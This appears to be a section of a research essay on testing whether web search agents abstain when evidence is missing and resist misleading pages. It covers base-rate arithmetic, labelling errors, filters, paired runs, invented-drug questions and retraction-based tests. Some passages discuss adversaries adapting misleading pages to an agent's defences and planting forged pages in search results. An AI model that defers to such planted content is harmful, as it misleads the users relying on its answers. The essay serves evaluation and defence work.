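*Page quality varies.* An agent trained on Wikipedia reads short, clean passages. On the web, it might get a login page instead of the trial report, or a cookie notice and half a table. An agent that learned to abstain after three useless results might count a page that failed to load as one of the three. SSRL's real search results had to be edited, which suggests that format alone can disrupt an agent.

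People who want to mislead search agents can see which pages work and change the ones that don't. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in a controlled environment that misleading content generally does more damage when it adapts to an agent's defences than when it is fixed. EchoSpec's agent trained on echoes that never changed in response to it, so its 28.9% deference rate may be too optimistic for the web.

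*Missing evidence may be more or less common on the live web than in training*, which changes what an agent should conclude from a fruitless search. Suppose the evidence is missing for 25% of the training questions, and the agent's searches fail on half of the others. After a fruitless search, there is a 40% chance that the evidence is missing (0.25/0.625). If the evidence is missing for only 5% of questions on the web, and a better search engine fails on only 20% of the others, that chance falls to 21% (0.05/0.24), so the agent has more reason to try another query.

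An agent that learned the first figure would give up too early on the web. The comparison of identical queries in ProMMSearchAgent gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. The agent answered about 20 more of the 246 questions correctly with Google than with the local collection. If it had learned to abstain on those 20 because Wikipedia had no answer, many of those abstentions would have been false once it could search Google.

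The opposite error is also possible. If the agent learned to abstain only when its results were plainly off topic, it may rarely abstain on the web, where a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, even if it is a forged trial report or a confidently worded forum post. Which error is more common will probably depend on the subject, and can't be determined from simulated tests alone.

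### Obstacles to a live test

The main obstacle with live retrieval is that nobody knows the correct response in advance. A person has to look for the evidence, and failing to find it doesn't prove that it doesn't exist.

Suppose evaluators have 1,000 questions, and 50 have no adequate evidence online. Two people search separately for each question, and each has an 80% chance of finding evidence that exists. If their failures are independent, both will miss the evidence for 4% of the other 950 questions, or 38. The evaluators will label 88 questions as ones where the agent should abstain, and 38 of those labels (43%) will be wrong. In practice the error rate would be higher, because two people tend to miss the same obscure pages.

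An evaluator can't delete a page from the web, so the alternative is to hide it with a filter between the agent and the search engine. But the same information may appear elsewhere, since news stories get reprinted and papers also exist as preprints, summaries and slides. If a fact appears on 20 pages and the filter independently catches each with a probability of 95%, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.95²⁰). This is why Munin's evaluators had to cut off web access when they removed papers from its local collection.

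Adding a page to real search results is easier than hiding one. Chen, Ren and colleagues mixed planted pages into real results, which gives a realistic test of whether an agent defers to the planted pages. This method tests abstention less well unless someone knows whether the genuine results contained enough evidence to answer.

Changing search rankings make paired tests harder to interpret. An evaluator might run the agent twice on each question, first with a trial report visible and then with it hidden. Any other page that appeared or disappeared between the runs could also change the response. One remedy is to also run the agent twice with the report visible. If the agent switches between answering and abstaining on 12% of questions when the report is visible in both runs, and on 20% when it is hidden in the second, only about 8 percentage points can plausibly be attributed to hiding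 the report.

Another remedy is to record the search results and replay them, which makes the test repeatable. But a recording covers only queries that someone has already made, so it returns nothing when the agent rewords a query, as a well-trained agent should after a failed search. A large stored collection of web pages with its own search engine would solve this, but the test would no longer be live.

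### Live tests that could still work

Questions about invented things avoid the labelling problem. If an evaluator makes up a drug and checks that its name appears nowhere online, the agent should abstain when asked whether the drug prevents strokes. Such questions test only how the agent handles missing evidence. The set also needs questions about obscure but real drugs, to catch an agent that always abstains. The invented names must also stay private, because once the test questions are online, the agent may find a page about the test, and other sites may copy the names.

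Publications and retractions can also provide pairs without anyone hiding a page. An evaluator could ask about a trial's result shortly before and after its publication, or ask a question that rests on a single paper before and after the publisher retracts it. The agent should switch from abstaining to answering once the result is published, and from answering to abstaining once the paper is retracted, unless other evidence remains. Asking unrelated questions on the same days would show how much the agent's behaviour changes for other reasons.

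Because such events are real, this design would include slow notices, outdated copies and newspapers that never mention the retraction. It would also produce few questions at a time. The evaluator can't know in advance which papers will be retracted, so getting the agent's answers from before a retraction would require asking about a large number of papers. A version that takes less work would start on the day of the notice and repeat the question each week to measure how long the agent keeps relying on the retracted paper.
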